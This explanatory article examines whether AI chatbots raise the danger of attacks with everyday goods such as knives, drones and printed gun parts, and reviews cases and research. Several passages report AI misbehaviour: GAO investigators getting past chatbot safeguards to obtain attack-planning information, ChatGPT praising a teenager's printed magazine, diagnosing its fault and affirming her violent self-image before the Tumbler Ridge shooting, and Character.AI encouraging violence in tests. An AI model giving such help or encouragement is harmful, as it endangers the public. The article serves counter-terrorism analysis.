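# AI-assisted physical attacks with everyday goods, and what can control them

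## Everyday goods as weapons, and where AI comes in

Most things that can hurt people are on sale for good reasons. Cooks need knives, commuters need cars, cleaners and gardeners need strong chemicals, and farmers and film-makers use small drones. Occasionally, someone uses one of these goods to attack people. Governments cannot ban them all without severely disrupting ordinary life, so they restrict a few and otherwise rely on police and criminal law. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to this problem in two ways. People planning violence now ask questions of chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that respond to typed requests, and engineers are starting to connect the same kind of software to machines that move. How much difference either development makes is disputed.

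### The terms

An item is *dual-use* if it has both ordinary lawful uses and a harmful one, as a kitchen knife does. The term covers nearly everything sharp, heavy or flammable, so calling an item dual-use does not settle whether to restrict it. The narrower term *everyday goods* means hardware and materials that the public can buy without a licence, such as a hobby drone, a desktop 3D printer or a tin of paint. Some of these are *precursors*, chemicals with lawful uses that can also be made into an explosive, a poison or a drug. For example, pharmacists in many countries keep certain cold remedies behind the counter because one of the ingredients can be used to make illegal drugs.

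Keeping a product behind the pharmacist's counter is an *object-level control*, a rule or technical limit on a thing, such as who may buy it or what it can do. So is making a hire scooter slow down automatically in a park. The law against assault is different because it applies to a person's conduct, whatever object they use.

Object-level controls work best against people who know only one way of doing something. A *general-purpose adversary* is an attacker, human or AI, that can work out many ways to cause the same harm and switch to another when one is blocked. Similarly, a commuter whose train is cancelled can still get to work by bus, by bicycle or in a neighbour's car, unless the train is the only way they know.

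*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have used. If a beginner bakes a decent loaf with a chatbot's help, the uplift is how much better it is than the loaf they would have baked with a cookbook and an internet search. The uplift may be zero. The cookbook and the search are the *baseline*, and much of the disagreement over AI and violence is about which baseline to use.

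Finally, a *threat model* is an explicit description of who attacks, with what means, by which steps and to what effect. A cyclist buying a lock usually has one in mind without stating it, such as a passing thief with hand tools and two minutes to spare. The lock is worth its price against that thief but probably not against a gang with a van. People who disagree about AI and everyday goods often have different attackers in mind. One person may be thinking of a lonely sixteen-year-old with a phone, while another is thinking of an armed group with its own workshops.

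Biological and nuclear weapons need to be treated separately from everyday goods. A nuclear weapon requires material that very few facilities can produce, and governments guard those facilities. A biological weapon requires a dangerous organism, laboratory equipment and trained people. The line between controlled materials and ordinary goods is less clear in biology than in nuclear physics, but in both fields an attacker has to go through a small number of places where someone can monitor or refuse them. Everyday goods are sold through millions of shops and web pages, mostly to ordinary customers. A safeguard that works for biological or nuclear weapons may therefore do little for everyday goods, and evidence about AI and pathogens transfers poorly to knives, drones and household chemicals.

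### Attacks with everyday goods before chatbots

The attacks behind current European policy were bombings with homemade explosives. The European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) lists the Paris attacks of 2015, the Brussels attacks of 2016, two attacks in Britain in 2017 (in Manchester and at Parsons Green in London) and a bombing in Lyon in 2019. According to *Tackling terrorism*, a 2019 European Parliament press release, about 40% of terrorist attacks in the EU from 2015 to 2017 involved such explosives. The release does not identify the attacks counted, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

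The Brussels bombings were the gravest of the 2016 cases involving explosives. On 22 March, the bombers attacked the airport and a metro station, killing 32 civilians and injuring more than 300. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2017) called it the only successful sophisticated plot in Europe that year. Its sophistication came largely from the people involved, an international network tied to the Paris attacks of the previous November, some of whose members had fought abroad. In July 2016, a man without such a network behind him drove a lorry into the Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people.

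In 2017, attackers again used both homemade explosives and ordinary vehicles, and they did so in the same months. Police Professional's *UK hit hardest by terror in 2017* reports 205 completed, failed and foiled attacks that year and 68 deaths. Ten of the attacks killed 62 people, 35 of them in the United Kingdom, where most died in the Manchester Arena bombing. The attackers in London in March and June, and in Barcelona in August, used weapons that, according to the Washington Institute, require no special skill or preparation.

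The use of consumer drones as weapons came out of a war zone. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in a drone by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria, killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. In January 2017, the group released a video showing nearly a dozen examples of modified quadcopters, which are four-rotor hobby drones, dropping munitions fairly accurately. *The Islamic State and Drones*, Rassler's study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, treats both as firsts. It places the campaign's peak in the spring of 2017, after which the campaign shrank along with the group.

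Islamic State's drones had a serious effect for a short while. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference about a day in early 2017 with 70 drones in the air over 24 hours, when the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt" and the troops could respond only with small arms. This is one commander's recollection rather than a measurement. VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones* reports his remarks, along with a West Point account of the supply line in which two Bangladeshi brothers appear to have shaped the programme through companies in the United Kingdom, Bangladesh and Spain. The aircraft were everyday goods, but the programme also had buyers, front companies, territory and time to practise.

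All of this happened years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody needs AI to turn shop goods into weapons. But the more elaborate efforts, Brussels and the drone campaign, relied on organisations that could supply know-how, encouragement and correction, which a person acting alone doesn't have. Whether a chatbot could provide some of that support is still an open question, and it can't be settled from this history.

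Most attackers today do act alone or nearly so, and they keep things simple. Europol, in its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), records 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU in 2025:

| Method | Attacks in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 |
| Bombing | 11 |
| Arson | 7 |
| Shooting | 5 |
| Damage to property | 2 |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 |
| Not specified | 4 |

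Attackers completed 22 of the 45, killing six people. Lone actors carried out twelve of the completed attacks: nine with a blade, one with a firearm, one with a vehicle and one with an improvised incendiary device. None of the twelve involved a homemade bomb, but Europol also reports that plotters still look for online manuals and publicly available explosive precursors, and that interest in drones and 3D-printed weapons continues. Still, lone attackers in Europe usually use knives, and they need very little advice to do so.

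### Three routes by which AI could matter

AI could add to this danger by advising a person, by operating a device on someone's instructions, or by pursuing harm on its own initiative. The evidence for these three routes is so uneven that grouping them as "AI-enabled attacks" mostly causes confusion.

The documented way AI contributes to these attacks is by giving advice. The person does everything physical, and the AI system explains, plans, corrects or encourages. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also examines twelve plots in which chatbots gave support. Europol likewise reports that extremists used AI applications for preliminary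 research before attacks, and the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), the EU's current counter-terrorism agenda, lists instruction manuals among the things extremists have produced with generative AI.

These sources establish that people used AI when planning attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that it made a difference. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that security agencies seldom release the details of what a suspect asked and what the chatbot answered. A plot in which someone consulted a chatbot might have gone the same way without it. The number of known cases also depends on what investigators look for. They now routinely search chat histories, so the count would grow somewhat even if attackers' use of chatbots hadn't changed.

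When an AI system operates the device, a person chooses the goal and the software does some of the steering, aiming or timing. Outside the armed forces, the evidence for this comes from tests. Researchers have had language models direct robots in laboratories, and in some trials they got the robots to attempt things the model should have refused. The twelve plots ICCT analyses all involved chatbots, and it mentions attacks through drones or autonomous vehicles only as a subject of earlier research. Cases in which AI only gave advice are easily misclassified as cases in which it operated the device. For example, researchers quoted by DW believe that Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, had AI help in modifying its drones. If they are right, this was still advice, because a human fighter rebuilt the drone and the account doesn't describe an AI system flying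 it.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system tries to hurt people without being told to. For physical harm with everyday goods, this is conjecture. The system would need an aim that its developer did not intend, a way to act in the physical world (through connected devices or people it could pay or deceive), and enough time before anybody noticed. None of these conditions is absurd, and the possibility deserves analysis because such a system would, almost by definition, be a general-purpose adversary that could use many methods and would not be tied to any of them. But an argument about what a system might do is a different kind of evidence from a court file, and the two should not be combined.

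### Three questions

The rest of the subject depends on three questions: whether AI adds real capability, whether restricting goods can work, and whether anyone can test either answer.

The two camps agree that would-be attackers can find weapons information without AI. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that they can do so fairly easily online, and that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful because success depends on many things at once. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, grants that a determined person will eventually find most of it. He worries about people who lacked the time, resources or ability, and about the difference between finding a manual and having "a bomb-making coach". Neither man claims that chatbots reveal secrets, but they disagree about what used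 to hold people back. AI changes little if the obstacle was scarce information, which was never very scarce, but a tool that is quick and always available could matter a good deal if people lacked patience and confidence.

A US government test points the same way. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that GAO investigators got usable attack-planning information from four leading chatbots in under twelve hours each, after getting past the safeguards. The information was not new, but GAO estimates that assembling it would otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is about the most direct statement of the speed argument available, but it does not measure uplift. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside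 sources and their own experience, and that GAO accepted it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Professional investigators are also a poor stand-in for the impatient beginner Hadley has in mind, and anyone with a plan would still have to carry out the attack.

Restricting goods is meant to "deny terrorists the means", as Julian King, then the EU's commissioner for security, put it in 2018. The EU's limits on selling explosives precursors to the public are the most developed attempt. No restriction can cover every weapon, and the Manchester bombing happened in the same year as the vehicle attacks in London and Barcelona. Restriction can still help, because an attacker who loses the preferred weapon may give up, make a mistake while looking for another, or settle for one that kills fewer people. The danger is that the replacement will be as deadly as the original, as Nice shows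 it can be. The value of restriction therefore depends mostly on how often attackers switch and what they switch to, and an AI adviser that can list alternatives on request might change that.

Testing is difficult because attacks are rare and their numbers vary widely from year to year. The European Commission reports 57 terrorist incidents in the EU for 2019, 120 for 2023 and 58 for 2024, and Europol reports 45 for 2025. The current precursor law dates from 2019, and it could appear to have failed or succeeded depending on which years are compared. The totals also combine stabbings and arson with bombings. The effect of chatbots is also hard to test. Dass expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way but does not expect AI to cause more attacks. Both could easily be true, since attackers adopt popular tools as everyone else does. A rise in AI-linked plots would therefore fit his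 view and Hadley's equally well. To tell the two views apart, researchers need a comparison with people who did not have the AI, which police files do not provide.

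## How AI advice could change the steps of an attack

To measure what AI adds to an attack, researchers first have to identify where it could help, usually by dividing the attack into stages. A research note on lone attackers in the UK, *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, found that the vast majority had a grievance, grew more intent on acting, gained capability "both psychologically and technically", and planned the attack. Researchers who study computer crime use finer divisions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks attacks into the tactics a hacker uses and estimates how much a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, would help with each. For some tactics, the modellers doubt that AI could help much, or that dividing the tactic further would improve the estimate.

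### Five stages and what stops people at each

Five stages are enough to describe attacks with everyday goods. The limits in this table are judgements about typical attacks that involve building or altering something.

| Stage | Usual limit | What an AI adviser could supply | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Information, though it is seldom scarce | A comparison of options | Good judgement in the person asking |
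| Acquiring goods | Materials | General knowledge of what shops sell | The goods, the money or the seller's consent |
| Making or adapting something | Skill | Explanations, including in the middle of the task | Practised hands |
| Checking that it works | Skill | Likely reasons for a failure | First-hand observation, or privacy to test |
| Carrying out the attack | Nerve | A plan and encouragement | Composure, or control over events |

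A knife attack has almost no third or fourth stage, and the first two take very little effort. Almost the only obstacle is nerve, so advice can add little except encouragement. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) reviews research showing a pattern that the same reasoning may explain. Lone actors complete fewer of their attacks than groups do and kill fewer people, about 0.62 per incident against 1.60. Lone actors in the United States are significantly more lethal, possibly because guns are easier to get there, and someone who can buy a finished weapon doesn't need the skill to make one.

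Attackers need nerve well before the last stage. *Terrorist Decision Making*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, draws on more than 80 autobiographies by terrorists. Many describe doubt, fear and stress while planning, then shaking hands and a pounding heart during the attack. Schuurman and his co-authors count overcoming the moral barrier to killing as part of capability, and cite research suggesting that this is harder alone than in a group. Most discussions of AI and weapons leave out these psychological demands because they treat capability as purely technical.

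### Four kinds of help

An AI adviser can help in four broad ways, which are easy to see in a harmless task such as baking bread. It can gather scattered public information into one answer, so the baker doesn't have to read a dozen websites. It can adapt that information to what the baker has, such as a small gas oven and a different flour from the one in the recipe. It can answer follow-up questions, which often come up halfway through, when the dough is sticky and the book says only to knead until smooth. It can also diagnose failure as an experienced baker would, by asking how warm the kitchen was and then picking the most likely cause of a flat loaf from the ten a cookbook might list.

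Terrorism researchers give much the same list. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that much of the information already exists online. They think the main change is that AI can organise and personalise it faster, and it can also help users work through problems as they arise. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026), Alexe likewise points to chatbots' ability to answer follow-up questions and keep track of a conversation across sessions, but she adds that the physical constraints remain. Those constraints are unusually severe for toxins and pathogens, which are her subject, but a chatbot can't supply physical tools in any field.

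The idea that novices lack a teacher more than a text is older than chatbots. *An Online University of Terrorism* (2015), from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, predicted that experienced jihadists would soon teach beginners live over encrypted video, and said this could have made a huge difference in past cases where amateurs had struggled. Rueben Dass, the Singapore researcher, told DW that people in conflict zones used to contact sympathisers on social media and urge them to attack, and that lone actors now turn to some extent to chatbots for that support. He doesn't think chatbots have replaced the humans.

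An AI adviser can diagnose a problem only from what the user reports, and a beginner often can't report the fault because noticing it is part of the skill they lack. Someone who has never seen properly kneaded dough can't say whether theirs is ready. Photographs help, but they don't convey how something feels, sounds or smells.

### What instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a person could memorise the physics of balance and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

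The political scientist Michael Kenney applied this idea to terrorism in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a report for the US National Institute of Justice that he wrote after five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. He uses the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which is the same everywhere and can be set out as steps in a manual. He uses *métis* for practical know-how, which people acquire by practising and which varies from place to place. He compares the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals behind the 2005 London bombings, which killed 56 people, including the bombers. Kenney judges that the doctors were worse at making bombs, although they were far better educated.

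Part of what he means by métis has nothing to do with weapons. Two veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda had picked as pilots for the September 11 attacks struggled to rent a flat in California and never learned to fly. Their replacements had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western city. A chatbot could plausibly help with some of this, such as finding a flat in a foreign country, which ordinary people already use chatbots to do, but flying an aircraft is a different kind of task.

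Kenney's account also explains why tacit knowledge is a barrier. Would-be attackers have to practise to improve, which exposes them to neighbours and police. Without practice, they make mistakes that attentive officers can also detect. In his 2010 academic article *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney disputes the belief that the internet is a reliable source of operational knowledge for terrorists. But according to VOX-Pol's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, the internet provided part of the operational education behind several high-profile attacks, even though much online training material was technically imperfect.

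The four kinds of help are not equally valuable to a novice. Gathering and adapting information produce a better manual, but the reader still has to make the object from it. A manual leaves gaps that an expert would fill without noticing, but a beginner finds them only when something goes wrong, and then doesn't know which step was at fault. With follow-up answers and diagnosis, the AI responds to what the person has done, as an instructor would. This doesn't transfer the skill, but it could shorten the practice needed to acquire it. Researchers have begun laboratory trials with novices to test whether it does so for hands-on work.

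The most direct testimony about using AI for diagnosis comes from experienced fighters. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI to troubleshoot weapons and to review attacks afterwards. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told her, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The interviews record what fighters remember and believe, and don't measure whether AI made them more accurate. The group also trained selected commanders to use AI and had units dedicated to it. People who already know their equipment can describe a fault precisely and spot a foolish answer, so they may get more out of AI diagnosis than beginners,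 who need it more.

### A worked example

Suppose that a would-be attacker has some probability of getting through each stage, and that the attack succeeds only if they get through all five. With invented numbers, let the probabilities be 0.8 for choosing a workable method, 0.5 for acquiring the goods, 0.3 for making or adapting something, 0.5 for checking it and 0.6 for carrying out the attack. The chance of success is the product:

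0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.036

Between three and four attempts in a hundred succeed. Now let AI advice change some of the numbers.

| Change | Chance of success | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.036 | 1 |
| First stage rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.045 | 1.25 times |
| Third stage rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.072 | 2 times |
| Every stage rises by a tenth of its value | 0.058 | 1.6 times |

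An adviser that gave everyone a workable method would raise the total by only a quarter, because four people in five were already getting past the first stage. Help that raised the success rate at the third stage from three in ten to six in ten would double the total. So a chatbot that can get a clumsy person through a single method may raise the total more than one that can list many methods.

The changes in the last row look small individually, with the third stage going only from 0.3 to 0.33, but together they raise the total by about 60%. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They find that AI only moderately worsens the likelier scenarios, including operational planning, but that small efficiencies can compound into large effects over time.

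The number of attacks also depends on how many people try. If 100 people each have a 0.036 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 3.6. If 200 people try with the same chance, it is 7.2, the same as doubling the third stage would give. AI could therefore increase harm by encouraging more people to try, even if it made no one more competent. The additional people would probably be less able or less committed than the first 100. If their chance of success were half as high, the expected total would be 5.4, still 50% more than 3.6.

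Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that AI can speed a person towards violence before any planning begins, by validating grievances and flattering existing beliefs. But she also said there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the companion app Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases in tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Nobody knows how often such replies move real people to act. Replies that put people off violence would reduce the number of attempts.

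### Where the model fails

Multiplying the numbers is valid if each one is the chance of passing that stage for people who have passed the earlier ones. But the stages are not independent, so it is a mistake to change one number and leave the rest alone, as the table does.

If AI advice doubles the chance of passing the third stage, half the people who pass it would have failed on their own. These people are probably worse at checking their work and keeping calm. If they have a 0.1 chance of getting through both of the last two stages, compared with 0.3 for the others, the overall chance of success is 0.048 rather than 0.072, and most of the apparent gain disappears.

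Confidence can also have the opposite effect. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people stay motivated to act only while they believe they can succeed. Help with making something could therefore strengthen someone's nerve for the last stage, or keep a person involved who would otherwise have lost interest. In one of the autobiographies in the CREST study, the former anarchist Ann Hansen recalled that a series of small illegal acts had left her feeling quite relaxed on missions. An adviser that provides a series of small successes might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

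In the model, each person also gets only one try, while real people fail and start again. If each try at the third stage had an independent 0.3 chance of success, a person would have a 0.51 chance of passing within two tries and 0.66 within three. But a beginner who can't tell what went wrong is likely to repeat the mistake, which makes the second try much less likely to succeed than the first. Diagnosis lets a person learn from a failure. It could also reduce the number of tries needed, and with it the exposure that, according to Kenney, makes practice dangerous for the attacker.

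For these reasons, the model is a poor forecasting tool. It is useful because people who apply it have to say which stage they think AI changes, and by how much.

### Does it matter that the information was already public?

Sceptics say that AI changes little at the stages of an attack that matter most. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) makes the fullest version of this case. It accepts that chatbots make research quicker, but argues that they mainly help people use information that was already available, and that current cases show gains in efficiency without new capabilities. GAO also acknowledged that what its investigators obtained was not new. In the sceptics' account, terrorists favour what is cheap, reliable and close at hand. Attackers used knives and vehicles while politicians were warning about weapons of mass destruction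 and cyberterrorism.

Sceptics also argue that execution is the real barrier. Byman and Subrahmanian are more worried than Glazzard and his co-authors, but they agree that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, and that AI can't eliminate these constraints. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that extremists had adopted generative AI relatively slowly and had used it mainly to improve things they already did, which also fits this argument. Juelich's interviews suggest that at least one organised group has since gone further.

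Advice can also harm the attacker. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently, a fault known as hallucination, and a novice would struggle to catch them. Glazzard and colleagues use the term *false affordance* for a tool that appears to offer help it doesn't give. A wrong answer could waste weeks, injure the user or draw attention to them, and investigators may get a warning from the conversation or later use it as evidence. In the worked example, bad advice would lower the chance of success at the third and fourth stages, and a user who trusted it could do worse than one with no adviser.

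One reply to the objection that this information is "already public" is that an AI adviser's speed, patience and ability to tailor advice to the person are themselves capabilities. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that people who raise the objection imagine a single paragraph that turns someone who can't build a device into someone who can. He thinks that small increments matter more for people who radicalise themselves. An adviser might correct a misunderstanding, settle a hesitation or take the project seriously, and these things add up over a long exchange.

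Quick answers can keep a person from losing motivation. Someone who would have given up after three frustrating weekends may not give up if the answers take an afternoon. A chatbot can also be asked the same question repeatedly, which is risky with a human adviser. A knowledgeable acquaintance who gets the same odd question five times may become suspicious and call the police. Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone actors rely on social ties and reveal their plans in many ways, often months or years in advance. If some of those conversations move to a chatbot, fewer people will be able to notice the plans, unless the company running the chatbot does. Finally, a chatbot can fit its advice to the person, whereas general instructions assume tools and experience that a beginner may not have.

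Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has tried to test the search-engine objection by comparing chatbots' answers with what automated web searches would find in a similar period. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that about a third of the responses from 27 models gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots merely repeat search results. But the organisation graded text, so the result doesn't show what people could do with the information they receive. Each test was also a single question with no follow-up. The organisation therefore considers its figure a lower bound, which is plausible, but the format also meant that the test did not cover the two kinds of help most likely to matter to a beginner.

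The sceptics are right that chatbots are less alarming as a source of information that is already public. But that point applies less to a tool that answers the next question or suggests why something failed. The sceptics' argument that attacks are hard to carry out is stronger, particularly for the last stage, because nothing in the counterargument shows that a chatbot can keep an attacker calm. Byman and Subrahmanian expect lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, with no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks, which is a reasonable reading of the limited evidence. The evidence is limited partly because few people have studied the question. Glazzard and colleagues note that a systematic review of research on AI and terrorism found 28 studies, only one of which discussed how easier access to information might benefit terrorists, and then only in passing.

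## What the known cases show

Three attacks in North America are usually cited as examples of AI-assisted violence, and in all three the attacker had another source of skill or help. There is fairly good public evidence that each attacker consulted a chatbot, but much less evidence about whether the answers made any difference. The quality of the evidence depends on whether police, prosecutors, a company or a journalist supplied it.

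### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself moments earlier. Seven other people had minor injuries. Within a week, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning and showed reporters some of his questions. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

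Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether Livelsberger needed the help. He probably didn't need much. An official at the federal agency that investigates explosions said the device was less sophisticated than he would expect from someone with Livelsberger's military experience. Livelsberger may have wanted something simple, but the case is still poor evidence that AI raises people's ability.

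On 17 May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injured four other people. The following month, US prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who lived in Washington state, with helping him. According to the criminal complaint, records from an unnamed AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. Prosecutors also alleged that Park had shipped him large amounts of an explosive precursor and had stayed for about two weeks at his home, where the two ran experiments in the garage. Park died in custody later that month, so no trial tested these claims. If they are true, Bartkus had materials, practice and a human partner, and the chatbot was one of several sources of information.

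The best-documented case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and brother dead at home, killed six people at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Most of what the public knows about her use of ChatGPT comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had closed an account of hers in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. According to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*, the company did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that she had used a second account, which it found only after her name became public.

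In November 2026, Mother Jones published details from her chat history, part of which its reporter had reviewed. From June 2025 until the month of the attack, she repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about building and using firearms. Some of the conversations were about 3D-printed parts and accessories, which some jurisdictions restrict. ChatGPT refused at least one request but gave advice in response to others. When she sent a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had printed, it praised her work. When she reported a fault weeks later, it suggested a cause and offered to help fix it. The conversations also covered homemade explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings.

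These exchanges matter more than anything published about Las Vegas or Palm Springs, because they concern an object that the attacker had already made and couldn't get to work properly. Search engines are worst at this kind of help, diagnosing a problem in the middle of a task. The chat history also contains much encouragement. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT affirmed to a teenager with a history of psychiatric hospitalisation that she was immoral, sadistic and fixated on death. If the chatbot contributed to the shooting, it may have done so more by strengthening her resolve than by improving her equipment.

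US court papers allege that Van Rootselaar also had help from a person. In October 2026, the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant of Bellingham, Washington, for conspiracy to commit murder. The complaint alleges that Bryant gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the shooting, and that the two talked every day on Discord, a messaging platform. They allegedly discussed guns, accessories, printing kits and possible targets. She had similar discussions with ChatGPT, which the court documents do not mention. Bryant has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

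It is still unclear whether any printed part played a role in the deaths. The complaint, citing Bryant, alleges that Van Rootselaar used some of her accessories in the attack, and the accessories it lists include printed ones. Canadian authorities have not published details of the two long guns, but unnamed sources told Mother Jones that they were a shotgun and a modified semi-automatic rifle. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. A part she had discussed with ChatGPT may well have been at the school, but nobody has shown publicly that she followed the advice, that it worked, or that a factory-made accessory would have worked less well.

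### Counting plots

Any one of these cases could be a fluke, so researchers have started to collect them. ICCT's set contains twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that involved chatbot support. It leaves out the many extremists who use generative AI only for propaganda, which keeps the focus on physical harm. Because every plot in the set involved a chatbot, the set can show how plotters use AI but not whether they do better than plotters who don't use it.

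For some reported cases, the only available account of AI use is a single sentence from the police. ICCT reports that officers in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and said that the suspect "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". In May, French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. Investigators said that AI had helped with the planning, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. "Planning" could mean anything from checking a museum's opening hours to designing a weapon. If a suspect only checked opening hours, the case counts as AI use but provides almost no evidence about danger.

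The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports a larger list from Tech Against Terrorism, with 30 cases and a combined death toll of more than 70. The list's scope is evidently wider than ICCT's, since it includes the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism links that plot to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda, whose "in-house engineer" had used both ChatGPT and YouTube for research. The death toll is for attacks where somebody had used AI, so it would include the Red Fort dead even if the engineer had learned everything important from YouTube. The National therefore goes further than the evidence when it writes that the industry "has already facilitated deadly attacks".

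Documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased markedly during 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber described in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Plotters used the tools to learn and plan faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive step-by-step guidance.

We can't calculate what share of all plots these cases represent because there is no suitable total. Europol's count of 45 attacks covers only the EU in 2025, while ICCT's set covers two continents and a longer period. The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026) reports that Europol keeps no statistics on what officials call nihilistic violent extremism, in which mostly young people commit violence for online status without a clear ideology. Definitions of it vary, and some of the acts fall under ordinary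 crime. An attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge could therefore appear in a list of AI-linked violence but not in the terrorism figures.

For everyday goods, the most useful way to divide plots would be by whether someone made or adapted something, because advice can matter more when they did. Las Vegas, Palm Springs and the Red Fort clearly involved making or adapting something, and Tumbler Ridge partly did.

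### The Boko Haram interviews

Individuals who consult a chatbot before an attack usually leave a few weeks or months of messages. The richest account of AI use over several years comes from an armed group, in Antonia Juelich's 57 interviews with former members of Boko Haram. Her study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026, covers both of the group's factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), aligned with Islamic State, and its rival, JAS.

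Juelich interviewed them face to face in north-eastern Nigeria. She had worked on the group for almost a decade, and she told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred militants' use of AI from what they left on forums and messaging channels. That method was bound to find propaganda, because that is what militants publish, while interviews can also reveal uses they don't publish.

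Her interviewees described an organised programme. Foreign operatives held training sessions in the camps, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, according to HSToday. The trainers supplied laptops and helped with accounts and paid subscriptions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions' dedicated AI teams had five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

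The former members said AI had helped them identify and maintain captured weapons, make more powerful explosives and improve weaponised drones. One fighter recalled an assault in which 60 of the 200 men sent were killed, and said AI taught them that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. He may be right, but losing almost a third of his force gives a commander a strong reason to try smaller units even without a chatbot's advice.

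After the army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP members who had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film asked AI how to do it. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the fighters practised repeatedly and cleared the trenches in their next attack. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The story fits Michael Kenney's point about tacit knowledge fairly well, since the riders still had to learn by riding. A group that will accept eighteen deaths to learn a stunt can get through a lot of trial and error with or without good advice, but few lone attackers could learn this way.

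#### When the interviews took place

Press accounts disagree about the dates, which matter because chatbots and their safeguards change from month to month.

| Account | What it dates | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| Premium Times | Interviews | 2025 to 2026 |
| Washington Examiner | Interviews | 2025 and 2026 |
| NDTV | Interviews | "Over the past year" |
| France 24 | Interviews | Latest in mid-2025 |
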